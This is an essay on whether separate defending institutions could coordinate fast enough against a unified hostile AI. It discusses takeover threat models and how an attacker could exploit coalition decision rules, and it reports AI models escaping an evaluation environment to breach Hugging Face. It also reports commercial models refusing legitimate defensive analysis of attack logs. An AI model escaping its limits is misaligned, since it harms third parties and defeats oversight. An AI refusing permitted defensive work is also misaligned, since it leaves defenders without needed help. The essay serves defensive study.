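# The cost of coordinating many defenders against a single AI attacker

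## Can separate institutions defend against a single AI attacker?

Many organisations share the defence against cross-border threats. Companies guard their own networks, national agencies issue warnings, and governments decide whether to respond, but none of them can give orders to all the others. Researchers who study the risks from advanced AI have asked whether these defenders could hold off a hostile AI system that acts under one plan, or whether they would lose too much time informing, persuading and waiting for one another. No such conflict has taken place, so the evidence consists of a theoretical debate, research on human alliances and organisations, and a growing number of real attacks in which AI agents did much of the work.

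*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes one such attack, in which a single operator ran twelve AI agents as one "attack mesh" against organisations in eleven countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. Each organisation could monitor its own systems, but national authorities knew at most what their own organisations told them, and nobody had the authority to order a response in all eleven countries.

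Official warnings about such attacks also came out piecemeal. Canada's cyber security centre published one on 21 November 2026, Italy's computer incident response team followed on the 23rd and Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre a day later, while Britain's had reported a rise in attacks with autonomous tools since September. The Italian bulletin described several agents that worked in parallel and compromised large numbers of systems within a few hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Are Now Hacking Critical Infrastructure on Their Own*). The Swiss had confirmed five cases, three of them at operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies urged owners to install security patches within 24 hours. Patching is a precaution, so the two times aren't directly comparable, but they give an idea of how fast each side moves. An agency that sees only its own country's share of the damage can't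 easily tell whether its neighbours face the same attacker.

A person set the goal in the case that Acronis investigated. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 during which AI models broke into an outside firm with no human directing them. These cases show that one attacker can already work across many owners' networks at once, though neither amounts to a hostile AI at war with human institutions.

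A *defensive coalition* is a group of agencies, firms or states that defend against a common threat while each keeps its own authority, budget and interests. A *unified AI adversary* is a hostile AI system, or many copies of one, that pursues one goal under one plan. *Coordination overhead* is the time, effort and effectiveness that defenders lose by acting through several institutions instead of one. A *decisive advantage* is one large enough that the other side can no longer prevent or reverse defeat. Companies recover from most break-ins, even bad ones, so a break-in alone usually doesn't give the attacker a decisive advantage.

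### What an attacker gains from the defenders' division

One advantage of a single attacker is speed. The coalition's *decision time* runs from the first usable sign of an attack to the start of an authorised response, and every institution that has to consent can lengthen it. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) reports that Google's analysts noted that such automated tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. A hasty attacker may therefore alert the defenders earlier, though whether this helps them depends on how long they then take to act.

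A single attacker may have the advantage of coherence, meaning that all its actions serve one plan. It can pause in one country while continuing in another, and use what it learned in the first nine networks to attack the tenth. Members of a coalition can each act sensibly and still get in one another's way. For example, a firm that cuts off an intruder at once protects itself, but may alert the intruder before another firm has worked out how it got in. It is disputed how much of this advantage a real AI attacker would have. The usual reason for expecting it is Wei Dai's argument that copies of one AI could cooperate far more easily than people do.

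The attacker also chooses the target. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree*, reports on one criminal whose agents attacked more than 100 companies. An attacker with that reach can try every company and break into whichever one has weak defences. A single giant defender would have weak points too, but its owner could move money and staff to the weakest one, whereas a company in a coalition has no claim on another member's budget.

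An attacker's speed, coherence and choice of target are best considered separately, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Agreeing in advance on permission to act would shorten the defenders' decision time but would not strengthen their weakest member. An attacker can also have one of these advantages without the others. A patient infiltrator is coherent but slow, for example, and a hundred careless copies of an AI may be fast but interfere with each other.

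### Bostrom's superpowers and the word "combined"

The question grew out of an older one, whether a single AI could take over the world. The best-known version of that worry is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which lists strategically important tasks at which an AI might excel: amplifying its own intelligence, economic production, technology development, strategic planning, hacking and social manipulation. Bostrom calls excellence at such a task a "superpower". To have one, an agent's capabilities must "substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization" (quoted in Drexler's 2019 *Reframing Superintelligence*), so at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time.

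K. Eric Drexler, who wrote this report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses the definition to separate two ideas that readers often confuse. "Supercapabilities" are abilities that are enormous by present standards, and any superintelligent system would have them. A superpower also requires a world in which nobody else has comparable abilities. Drexler accepts that such a world could come about. If AI research sped up sharply, the leader in a development race might pull far ahead of the runner-up and gain a decisive advantage. He insists only that this depends on the path taken and partly on choice.

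Both writers measure the defenders by their combined skill, but a coalition may never be able to use all of it. Suppose ten states each have 10 units of skill at some task and a hostile AI has 40. Against the combined 100, the AI has no superpower. But if coordination overhead uses up two thirds of that total, the states have about 33 units left and the AI is ahead. If the AI can defeat one state before the other nine agree to help, it faces only that state's 10 units.

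By Bostrom's test, an AI has a superpower if its capability A substantially exceeds D, the sum of the defenders' capabilities. But the outcome of a contest would depend on whether A exceeds cD, where c is the share of D that remains after coordination losses. Bostrom's word "combined" implies that c is 1, which is the point in dispute. Nobody has measured c for a contest of this sort, and it surely varies with the task. Ten teams can search ten different programs for flaws with little communication, so c may be close to 1 for that task. It may be close to 0 when all ten have to agree before any can act. If c is low, an AI could gain a decisive advantage over a coalition without having a superpower in Bostrom's sense.

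### Drexler's prepared world

In section 32 of the report, Drexler argues that hostile superintelligent agents need not endanger world stability if the world prepares before they arrive.

Drexler expects advanced AI to appear as *superintelligent-level services*, his term for AI systems that do bounded tasks, such as translation or engineering design, at above-human level without being agents with goals of their own. As developers automate AI research, they produce more of these services, including the service of developing new ones. On this view, nobody has to build an ambitious, self-directed agent along the way, so the world could have superintelligent-level tools before it has superintelligent adversaries.

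People could then apply those tools to defence. Drexler wants security services that are "genuinely defensive", because much of what is now called defence relies on the threat of attack. Deterrence needs offensive weapons, which alarm neighbours and lead to an arms race.

Defenders prepare unopposed because the hostile agents do not exist yet. AI systems simulate attacks and defences as red teams and blue teams. The organisers can make the attackers stronger by giving them methods that nobody has invented yet, and can give the proposed defences as large an advantage in numbers and resources as they like. They then deploy the designs that hold up with a wide margin of safety, before anyone needs them.

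Finally, strong defences constrain any agents that appear later. Surveillance in this scheme has to put a reliable upper limit on the physical means an untrusted actor could possess, but it does not have to uncover the actor's intentions. Security measures then forestall any threat those means could pose. Drexler concludes that in a prepared world "mere superintelligence would not confer superpowers".

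This argument is conceptual, and Drexler calls it an abstract sketch. Of its premises, the order of arrival has held up worst. General-purpose models now provide the services and also run as agents, and the July 2026 break-in came from models that OpenAI was still evaluating. Drexler has since granted that language models may make general agents easier to achieve than he had thought. He also points out that some operating systems, such as seL4, come with mathematical proofs of security. But these systems protect only the owners who install them, and the agents in the Italian campaigns were scanning for weak passwords and known vulnerabilities.

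The larger gap is the question of who would command the security services. Drexler describes them as "impartial" and sets aside "thorny, path-dependent questions" about human perceptions, preferences and actions. He acknowledges that the transition would depend on how well the interests of powerful, risk-averse actors align, but doesn't develop the point. Elsewhere in the report he argues that competition gives leaders little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, so people would presumably stay in charge, but he doesn't say which people. Surveillance that can bound every actor's physical means has to reach into every state's factories and data centres, including those of states that object. Someone must decide where to set the limits, and someone must have the right to enforce them.

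If one body holds that power, it faces the objections Drexler raises against a single benevolent AI taking control of the world: people would not trust it, and powerful actors would move to stop it. If many bodies share the power, coordination overhead returns, both during the years of preparation and in the crisis. The preparation is "unopposed" only in the sense that no AI opposes it, and rival governments could still oppose much of it.

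Drexler also claims, in section 33, that the world's aggregate AI capacity will greatly exceed that of any single system. The word "aggregate" raises the same difficulty as "combined". He concedes that fast progress behind proprietary tools could concentrate the strongest capabilities in one leading organisation, in which case even the total might be less reassuring.

### The case for a single defender

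Drexler later named his preferred arrangement the "open agency". In it, people supply guidance and delegate planning and implementation to AI systems. *The Open Agency Model* contrasts this arrangement with an opaque, unitary agent. Drexler wrote on an online forum that he knew of no persuasive argument for the superior value or safety of powerful unitary agents.

Roman Leventov, who had sketched an agent design in *An LLM-based "exemplary actor"* (2023), replied that Drexler had left out the biggest reason to keep discussing unitary agents. He argued that they will be attractive for economic and later for military and political purposes, so somebody will build them regardless of the safety case. To counter the ones that go wrong, Leventov wanted "guardian" agents that were also unitary, aligned with human interests, and able to complete the OODA loop of military theory (observe, orient,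 decide, act) as quickly as a rogue agent. He wrote that an open agency would take longer to complete each loop.

Another participant objected that no military would hand a whole war to a self-modifying system, because testers could never be sure that the system in the field was the one they had approved. To this participant, it seemed sensible to stop at AI in limited, clearly separated roles. Leventov replied that self-modification was unimportant. He argued that the advantage comes from keeping the full operational picture in one place and deciding from there, which shortens the decision cycle and keeps decisions coherent across fronts and over time. An AI only modestly above human level might already get nearly all of both benefits. He also worried that automation would escalate, because a rival that automates slightly more of its forces can disrupt the slower side's decision cycle, so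 each side needs the capability to automate everything. He made an exception for psychological warfare, which he thought too slow for a longer cycle to be a handicap.

This reply isn't based on a model or measurement, and Leventov's own views on speed limit how far it applies. In another exchange in 2023, he guessed that an agent that takes tens of minutes to respond is about as powerful, on the scale of a civilisation, as one that takes a second, though he said these were intuitions and might be wrong. If they are right, a well-built network of AI services could keep pace with a unitary agent, and the problem would be the institutions around it, because an agency can lose days waiting for a minister, an ally and a company's lawyers, while a program waiting for another program may lose seconds.

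Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, disagrees with Drexler about what developers will build. In a comment that the blog Astral Codex Ten reprinted in *open thread 208*, Ngo expects "unified non-modular AGIs", meaning general AI systems that are not assembled from separate parts. He had argued in 2019 that many complex tasks don't break up into separable subtasks. His example was his own review of Drexler's ideas, because he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind for most of the writing. Planning a defence on several fronts may well be such a task. If so, defenders who relied on separate services would be less capable as well as slower.

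Defenders may also have too little time to coordinate. In an exchange in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, a critic asked what anybody would do with weak AI systems that could save the world from stronger ones six months later. Drexler agreed that this was the key question and replied that systems that look weak in that sense can still excel at bounded work in engineering design, strategic planning and red-team testing. His reply reasonably addresses what defenders could know by the end of the six months, but not whether dozens of governments could agree on a plan and carry it out in that time. Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, has also raised doubts about what defenders would actually do with capable AI.

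### What the answer depends on

Time matters both during a crisis and before it. In a crisis, the coalition responds soon enough only if the time it takes to decide, plus the time its response needs to take effect, is shorter than the time the attacker needs to get from the first usable sign to a decisive advantage. A week of consultation hardly matters if the attacker needs a year, but it makes the response too late if the attacker needs only an afternoon. Before the crisis, preparedness depends on how long the members have to prepare and how much of that time they spend preparing rather than negotiating.

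Coordination overhead decides the outcome only when A is between cD and D, which in the arithmetic above means an attacker with more than 33 units and fewer than 100. Above that range, the defenders would lose even if they merged into one perfectly run organisation, and below it they win despite poor coordination. A higher c narrows the range, as does anything that lets the coalition survive the loss of its weakest member.

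The attacker also needs a value for c. Copies of an AI that are spread over networks they do not control, and are hiding from people who are looking for them, may also have to inform and wait for one another. If they lose as large a share of their strength this way as the defenders do, being divided does not put the defenders at a relative disadvantage.

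## What it costs separate organisations to communicate and agree

Economists have modelled the losses that lower c, the usable share of the defenders' combined strength, since the 1960s. Most of their models describe firms, and all are mathematical arguments supported by at most a few business cases. Each model isolates one reason why ten organisations rarely achieve ten times as much as one, and these reasons need different remedies.

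### How many channels a coalition needs

A common way to estimate the burden of coordination is to count pairs of organisations. If each of n organisations has to deal separately with every other, there are n(n−1)/2 channels, because each organisation has n−1 channels and each channel is shared by two organisations. Ten organisations have 45 channels and fifty have 1,225, so five times as many organisations need about 27 times as many channels.

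*The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks's book on managing software projects, distinguishes work that people can divide up without talking, such as picking cotton, from work whose parts depend on one another. When the parts depend on one another, communication takes up some of the time that dividing the work was supposed to save, and beyond some point adding another worker slows the project. Newcomers also need training, which only people who already know the job can give. In Brooks's example, three programmers on a four-month job reach their first milestone a month late. The manager adds two more, one of the original three spends a month teaching them, and the project is as late as if nobody had joined. A coalition that admits new members during an attack would have the same problem.

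A coalition of n organisations needs at most n(n−1)/2 two-way channels, and usually fewer, because few organisations need to talk to all the others. Simon (1962) gave a general explanation in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those within them. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out within a room in hours but across the building in days. Over short periods, each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others. Over long periods, it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. Simon thought departments in an organisation were much like the rooms, since most people deal with one boss, a few subordinates and a handful of colleagues.

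Suppose fifty organisations form five groups of ten, such as one for banks and one for hospitals. If everyone within a group talks to everyone else in it, each group has 45 channels, for a total of 225. If one liaison officer per group also talks to the other four, that adds ten. The coalition then has 235 channels, instead of the 1,225 it would need if every organisation talked to every other. A clearing house that exchanged messages with each organisation would need only 50, but all communication would then depend on it.

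This works as long as the groups affect each other only weakly. Simon made an exception for consumer spending, which is strongly linked to most industries in the economy. A cloud provider or a widely used operating system is similarly linked to many defenders. An attack through it would reach hospitals and banks at the same time, and a liaison officer's summary might leave out a detail that the other group needed. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises the related objection that if the links between subsystems are non-linear, small differences can have large consequences, and one subsystem's influence becomes hard to separate from another's. A coalition may therefore need few communication channels on an ordinary day but many more during an attack.

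Brooks added that the problem is worse when three or more parties have to decide something together. The formula gives the maximum number of channels but doesn't estimate how many hours people will spend on them.

### The size at which another member stops helping

Counting channels leaves out the reason for having many members. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy included it in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992). In their model, a team has to complete a range of tasks, all of them necessary, so its output is only as high as that of the task it does worst. The n members start out identical and divide the tasks equally, and each becomes better at its tasks as its share gets narrower.

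The benefit per member, B(n), therefore rises with the size of the team. So does the coordination cost per member, C(n). In a larger team people have more reason to shirk and more chances to hold the others to ransom, and misleading messages or plain mistakes are likelier to stop the work. Net output per member is

y = B(n) − C(n),

and the best size is the one at which the gain from a slightly larger team equals the extra cost of coordinating it. If coordination were free, the best team would include everybody.

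An invented example shows how much the cost of coordination matters. Suppose each member of a team of n produces B = 10√n units before coordination and loses C = n−1 units to it, so that a lone defender produces 10. Output per member is then highest in a team of 25, at 26 units each. The team produces 650 units in total, compared with 250 if its members worked separately. If coordination costs twice as much, the same team produces only 2 units per member, or 50 in total, and its members would produce more by working separately. The best team size falls to six, with about 14.5 units each.

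The example also shows that c can exceed 1, because a coalition whose members can specialise may be stronger than the sum of its parts. The value of c is 2.6 at the lower cost and 0.2 at the higher. A factor-of-two difference in cost therefore determines whether the 25 defenders gain or lose by working together, and nobody has measured that cost for defensive coalitions.

Becker and Murphy maximise output per member, which makes sense for firms in competitive markets. A coalition under attack may care more about its total strength, and by that standard it should be larger. With the lower cost, the total in the example keeps rising up to about 57 members. But coalitions can seldom choose their size freely, since geography and the attacker largely determine who is involved. Becker and Murphy also doubt that competition alone will produce the best teams when the members belong to different firms.

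They also find that larger and more specialised teams become worthwhile as knowledge grows. A general practitioner can treat most childhood illnesses, but a rare cancer needs a specialist. If defence against AI systems comes to require deep expertise in many fields, defenders will gain more from dividing the work and depend more on one another.

### Orders that lose accuracy, reports that lose time

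Some losses grow with the number of levels between the people who decide and the people who act. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) models a hierarchy in which each level carries out only a fraction of what the level above intended. If that fraction is 0.9, 0.9⁵, or 0.59, of the original intention is left after five levels, compared with about a third if it is 0.8.

An order to disconnect a certain type of device might pass from an alliance council to a national government, a ministry, a regulator, a company and its technicians, which makes five transfers. Fewer levels would help, but each superior would have more subordinates. Reaching about a thousand companies takes five levels if everyone passes the order to four others, and three if everyone passes it to ten. If each transfer preserves 0.9 of the intention, five levels preserve 0.59 of it and three preserve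 0.73. But a superior with ten subordinates has less time for each, and if the fraction preserved per transfer drops to 0.84 as a result, three levels also preserve only 0.59.

The figure of 0.9 is only illustrative, and the model's assumption that each level adds errors and corrects none is pessimistic. A technician who can telephone the person who wrote the order may recover most of what was lost. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates hierarchies of three to eleven levels to explore several such remedies, including mentoring, closer ties between superiors and subordinates, and a second hierarchy alongside the first. In a later simulation study, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) let the quality of communication change over time, whereas Williamson had held it fixed. They conjecture that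 every hierarchy eventually becomes permanently uncontrollable, even if nothing around it changes. This seems more of a concern for an alliance that lasts decades than for a single week of crisis.

Information also takes time to move up a hierarchy. *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) models this delay by treating managers as processors with limited capacity. In this model, an organisation is efficient if it needs few managers and has a short delay between receiving information and carrying out the decision. *Efficient Parallel Addition*, a follow-up paper, describes the managers' work as simply adding numbers.

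Suppose 64 reports arrive at once and adding one number takes one step. One manager needs 64 steps. Eight managers can each add up eight reports in eight steps. Four of them then hand their subtotals to the other four, two of those four hand theirs to the other two, and one of those two hands its subtotal to the last, which takes three more steps and makes 11 in all. With 32 managers the job takes seven steps, two for each manager to add up a pair of reports and five to combine the subtotals. With 64 managers it still takes seven, and adding more won't reduce it further, because the subtotals have to be combined and each round of combining must wait for the one before.

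The minimum delay grows slowly, by one step each time the number of reports doubles, so 1,024 reports need 11 steps. The length of each step matters more. Seven steps may take less than a second if each is a message between two programs, but they take a week if each is a daily meeting.

*The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) treats the cost of communication as the time people need to absorb what others send them. People can reduce that time by specialising in one type of information. Dividing the work among several people is worthwhile when the gain from specialising outweighs the time spent communicating. The efficient networks are centralised, and people delegate only when they have too much to do. A coalition could set up such a centre, but its members would have to agree on who runs it and what to send it.

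Delay is a further difficulty when the situation is changing quickly. In *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, Timothy Van Zandt and Radner point out that a manager cannot read fresh data while reading a subordinate's report, so spreading the work over more people doesn't always reduce delay. A summary that has gone through seven steps describes the attack as it was seven steps ago. Patacconi (2009), in *Coordination and delay in hierarchies*, finds that hierarchies tend to become flatter as urgency increases, at least when the returns to specialisation are high. A flatter hierarchy would also help with Williamson's problem, because it has fewer levels at which an order can go wrong.

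### What an institutional boundary adds

All of this can happen inside a single company. When the people involved work for different institutions, the first thing they lack is a common superior who can settle disagreements, as a director can between two departments. States, for example, have no such superior. Having one can be useful even if it rarely intervenes. The economist Robert Gertner modelled a headquarters that steps in only when bargaining between divisions breaks down, and found that its presence may encourage the divisions to share information.

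Institutions try to coordinate through agreements. Becker and Murphy observe that rules coordinate specialists within a firm, while contracts coordinate those in different firms. But nobody can write an agreement that covers every kind of attack. If the agreement does not say who may shut down a shared cable, the members have to settle the question during the attack, and the member whose consent is needed most urgently can demand the most in return.

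Secrecy adds steps, since someone has to check each message before it goes out. It can also make the result wrong. Radner's managers get the right total because nobody counts a number twice. But two intelligence agencies that hide their sources from each other may both pass on a claim from the same informant, and a third agency would mistake this for independent confirmation.

Institutions also tend to use different technical languages. In a model by Jacques Crémer, Luis Garicano and Andrea Prat, a common language makes it easier for units to coordinate but suits each unit's own work less well than a specialised one. A hospital and a power company have good reasons to describe the same intrusion differently, so someone has to translate between them.

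Finally, the members want different things. Each would like the others to pay for the common defence, and even those willing to pay may disagree about how to respond. A common headquarters is not always the best way to deal with these differences.

### When separate decisions beat a common headquarters

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American politicians argued about whether to put a single director in charge of the country's intelligence agencies. A member of Congress, Jim Ramstad, said that the agencies needed better coordination and therefore an overall director. The military consultant Joe Galloway replied that some competition and independence were good for intelligence. Kellogg Insight (2008), a business school's magazine, used the dispute to introduce a study by three economists, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*

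Their model has two divisions, each with one decision to make. A division loses money if its decision does not suit its local conditions, and also if the two decisions do not match. The first division's profit is

K − (d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²,

where K is the most it could earn, d₁ and d₂ are the two decisions, θ₁ describes its local conditions, and δ measures how much a mismatch matters. Two countries that must decide how strictly to filter the traffic on their networks are in a similar position. Each has its own industries to consider, but a large difference between them gives an attacker an easy way in.

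Only a division's own manager knows its local conditions. Each manager puts a weight λ, between one half and one, on their own division's profit and the rest on the other's. Under centralisation, both managers report to a headquarters that weights the two divisions equally and makes both decisions. Under decentralisation, they send each other one message and then decide separately. Nobody can prove that a message is true or commit in advance to how they will respond to one, so the managers have a motive to exaggerate.

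Managers always tell headquarters more than they tell each other, because headquarters cares about both divisions. This gap narrows as coordination becomes more important (as δ rises). Headquarters then gives less weight to local conditions and imposes a compromise, so the managers exaggerate more to pull the compromise their way. When the managers communicate directly with each other, they exaggerate less as δ rises, because each is keener to match the other's decision and takes the other's message more seriously.

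According to the paper's formulas, if managers put a weight (λ) of 0.6 on their own division's profit and the importance of coordination (δ) is 1, each would like headquarters to overestimate their division's special circumstances by 12.5 per cent and the other manager to overestimate them by 26 per cent. If δ is 10, the figures are 19 and 21 per cent. The listener knows about this temptation to exaggerate, so a manager can convey only a rough range, which widens as the temptation grows. As coordination becomes more important, headquarters loses most of its advantage as a listener, while the managers still know local conditions better.

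Separate decisions do better than a headquarters for every finite value of δ above zero when λ is strictly between one half and 17/28, or about 0.61. This means each manager has to value a dollar of the other division's profit at 65 cents or more. If the managers are more selfish than that, separate decisions still do better when coordination matters little, but a headquarters does better when coordination matters and the managers are biased enough.

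Can independent institutions meet this condition? Alonso and colleagues describe two companies that fit their argument, though they knew of no statistical test of it. Until 1918, General Motors paid its division managers a share of their own division's profits, and some managers acted against the company's interests. It later set up committees where the divisions exchanged information, and introduced a bonus plan that also rewarded contributions to the whole company's profit. Alfred Sloan, who ran the company, thought the bonus plan mattered almost as much as the committees. At British Petroleum, managers who did well for their own unit but rarely helped the others could keep their jobs, but usually stopped getting promoted.

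Alonso and colleagues note that the owners of one company can align its managers' incentives in more ways than the owners of separate companies can. States have no such common owner. A government would be unusually generous if it valued damage abroad at 65 per cent of damage at home, unless the damage was likely to spread back across the border. Close allies with a shared power grid might come near that threshold, but rivals surely would not. In the model, a common headquarters is the better arrangement for rivals, but they are also the least likely to accept one.

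Separate decisions work less well when the divisions are unequal. If one division decides first, it chooses what suits it and leaves the other to adjust, and the two communicate less well. Decisions by headquarters then work better than separate ones at any level of bias, once coordination matters enough. The same is true if one division is larger than the other. Both conditions are common in alliances, where the strongest member often acts first. Even then, separate decisions remain better if the bias is small enough and the divisions are not too unequal in size.

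When λ is exactly one half, the managers have no reason to mislead anyone, and both arrangements reach the best possible result. An AI adversary is in this position if its copies share one goal.

### Should one body be able to act alone?

Organisations that are honest and want the same thing still make mistakes. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) asked how an organisation's structure turns individuals' mistakes into mistakes of the whole. Their examples are investment projects, but the argument applies equally well to warnings of an attack.

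Suppose two agencies each recognise a real attack with probability 0.8 and raise a false alarm with probability 0.1, and their errors are independent. If both must agree before anyone responds, the probability of a response is 0.8² = 0.64 when there is an attack and 0.1² = 0.01 when there isn't. If either can act alone, the probabilities are 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

The two rules give different results only when the agencies disagree, which happens in 32 per cent of real attacks and 18 per cent of harmless events. The either-may-act rule is better if acting in those disputed cases does more good than harm. It is better here if real attacks and harmless events are equally common and the stakes are equal, because for every 100 of each, it leads to action against 32 more attacks and 18 more harmless events.

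But in practice most warnings are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 warnings are real attacks. If both agencies must agree before responding, they catch 64 attacks and respond to 99 false alarms. If either may act alone, they catch 96 and respond to 1,881. The second rule catches 32 more attacks but adds 1,782 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if stopping an attack does at least 56 times as much good as a needless response does harm. That is probably true when the response is blocking an internet address, but it may not be when the response is shutting down a national payment system, unless the attack could be catastrophic.

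With more members, the gap between the rules widens. The following figures use the same agencies and still assume that their errors are independent.

| Who must recognise the attack | Response to a real attack | Response to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One agency on its own | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Both of two | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Either of two | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| All of ten | 0.11 | almost 0 |
| Any one of ten | almost 1 | 0.65 |
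| At least four of ten | 0.999 | 0.013 |

If ten competent agencies had to agree unanimously, they would miss almost nine attacks in ten. Requiring only four votes out of ten would produce fewer missed attacks and fewer false alarms than relying on a single agency. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies such intermediate rules and works out how large a committee should be and how much consensus to require, given the cost of each evaluation. But the advantage depends on the agencies making independent errors. If all ten buy their threat data from the same company and always make the same mistakes, their combined vote is no more accurate than a single agency's.

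People also adjust to the rule. When Sah and Stiglitz let decision-makers choose their own thresholds, those who could act alone became stricter, because they knew that nobody would check their decisions and that another firm had already rejected some of the projects they saw. Those who needed a second approval were more lenient. Suppose the two agencies both lower their thresholds until each recognises 94 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm 30 per cent of the time. Joint approval then recognises 88 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm 9 per cent of the time, which is slightly better than one agency at its original threshold. A veto is therefore less harmful if each holder knows that the other will also look carefully.

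Adjusting the thresholds can reverse which arrangement is better. A larger share of bad projects counts against letting either party act when thresholds are fixed. But Sah and Stiglitz found that, with adjustable thresholds, equal stakes and one simple pattern of errors, letting either party act is better whenever most projects are bad.

Permission to act alone also saves time, because neither agency has to tell the other what it has seen. The response can start as soon as the quicker one decides to act. A joint decision takes at least as long as the slower agency needs, and longer if the two examine the evidence in turn. The formulas leave out this delay and the harm that one member's action can do to another.

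### An opponent who adapts

These models leave out some things that would help the defenders. In the model by Alonso and colleagues, managers exchange a single round of messages and never meet again, but allies deal with each other for decades and can stop believing a member that exaggerates. Agencies that have practised a response together also need fewer messages to carry it out, because each already knows what the others will do.

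The most serious omission from these models is an opponent who deliberately disrupts coordination, and it makes them understate the attacker's advantage. In all of them, difficulties arise by chance or from the members themselves. Local conditions vary at random, good and bad projects arrive at random, and nobody tries to give Radner's managers false numbers. A hostile AI could find out how the coalition makes decisions and plan around it.

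A rule that is best against random errors can be a poor one against an attacker who knows the rule. If both agencies must agree before responding, an attacker who knows this has to hide from only one of them. If it lowers one agency's chance of recognising the attack from 0.8 to 0.2, the chance of a joint response falls from 0.64 to 0.16. If either agency could act alone, the chance of a response would still be 0.84. But an attacker who knows that either may act can send decoys. If each agency mistakes a decoy for an attack half the time, three decoys in four set off a costly response, and the coalition may then decide to require joint approval after all.

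The attacker can exploit specialisation in the same way. In Becker and Murphy's model, output depends on the task that the team does worst, so if one specialist drops out and nobody can take over, the whole team produces nothing. An accident would only occasionally affect the sole expert on a particular control system, but an attacker would look for that expert first. The coalition can train a second expert, but it would lose some of the gains from specialising that made it worth having so many members.

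## How long a coalition takes to decide, and how fast attacks now move

Most of the economists' models count steps or messages, but the number of hours a decision takes matters more to a coalition under attack. Laboratory games, two NATO campaigns, exercises with government officials and the records of recent intrusions give some idea of that time. Nobody has measured how long a coalition takes to decide when it faces a hostile AI with goals of its own.

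### From the first sign to an authorised response

Decision time has five parts. Defenders have to recognise that an attack is under way (detection), tell the others who need to know (sharing), find out who is behind it (attribution), get permission to respond (authorisation) and start the response (action). Inside a single company, one engineer may do all five in a few minutes. When several institutions are involved, each part tends to end with one institution handing over to another, and the evidence that identifies the attacker may be on someone else's computer.

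The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gives some idea of what takes time in responding to an attack. The models began trying to leave their test environment around 9 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from the 11th to the 13th, according to Reuters sources cited in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026). It isn't clear how long detection took. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion earlier that week. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* repeats a newspaper report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July, the first day of the intrusion. Hugging Face has since changed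 its alarms so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face was able to defend itself without knowing whose AI had attacked it. It closed the weaknesses that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. It needed no outside permission because the machines were its own.

Attribution took much longer. OpenAI's staff reportedly found evidence on the weekend of 18 July, a week after the intrusion began, in their own logs, which Hugging Face could not have searched. OpenAI named its models publicly on the 21st, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Other companies held further traces, because the models had also used accounts on four other services, one as a relay and another to store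 data. In an update a week later, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was still notifying the owners. If the models had still been active on 16 July, only OpenAI could have switched them off at the source, and Hugging Face did not know whom to ask.

Boundaries between institutions don't explain all of this delay. If the reported dates are right, OpenAI's own logs contained signs of the escape for about nine days before anyone at the company connected them with the intrusion.

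A supplier's rules also delayed Hugging Face's response, though the supplier had no say in it. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse its record of more than 17,000 attacker actions, but the commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because their safety filters did not distinguish a defender's analysis from an attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's. The team switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

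### Boyd's loop and the limits of speed

The usual argument for fast decisions comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist. Boyd described conflict as a contest between two repeating cycles. Each side observes what is happening, orients itself by interpreting its observations using experience and expectations, decides what to do, and acts. A side that completes its cycle sooner can change the situation before the other has finished responding to the last change, so the slower side's actions fit circumstances that no longer exist. Leventov's case for unitary "guardian" agents rests on this observe-orient-decide-act loop.

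Each member of a coalition has its own decision loop, and a joint response requires another loop that includes them all. Detection and sharing are part of observing, attribution is mostly part of orienting, and authorisation is part of deciding. Each member can complete its own loop quickly while the joint loop stalls, for instance because two members disagree about what they have seen.

The main criticism is that many of Boyd's followers treat the loop as a race. Frans Osinga, a Dutch air force officer and scholar, argued in *Science, Strategy and War* that this reading misses most of Boyd's theory. Boyd considered orientation central, and cared as much about adapting and varying the tempo as about going faster. If a side misunderstands the situation, speeding up only makes its mistakes happen sooner.

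A coalition sometimes benefits from deciding more slowly. Members who see different parts of an attack may understand it better together than any of them could alone, if they can combine their evidence in time. Records of decision time seldom separate time spent comparing evidence, which may improve the decision, from time spent waiting for someone to sign a finished warning, which does not.

### Five approvals

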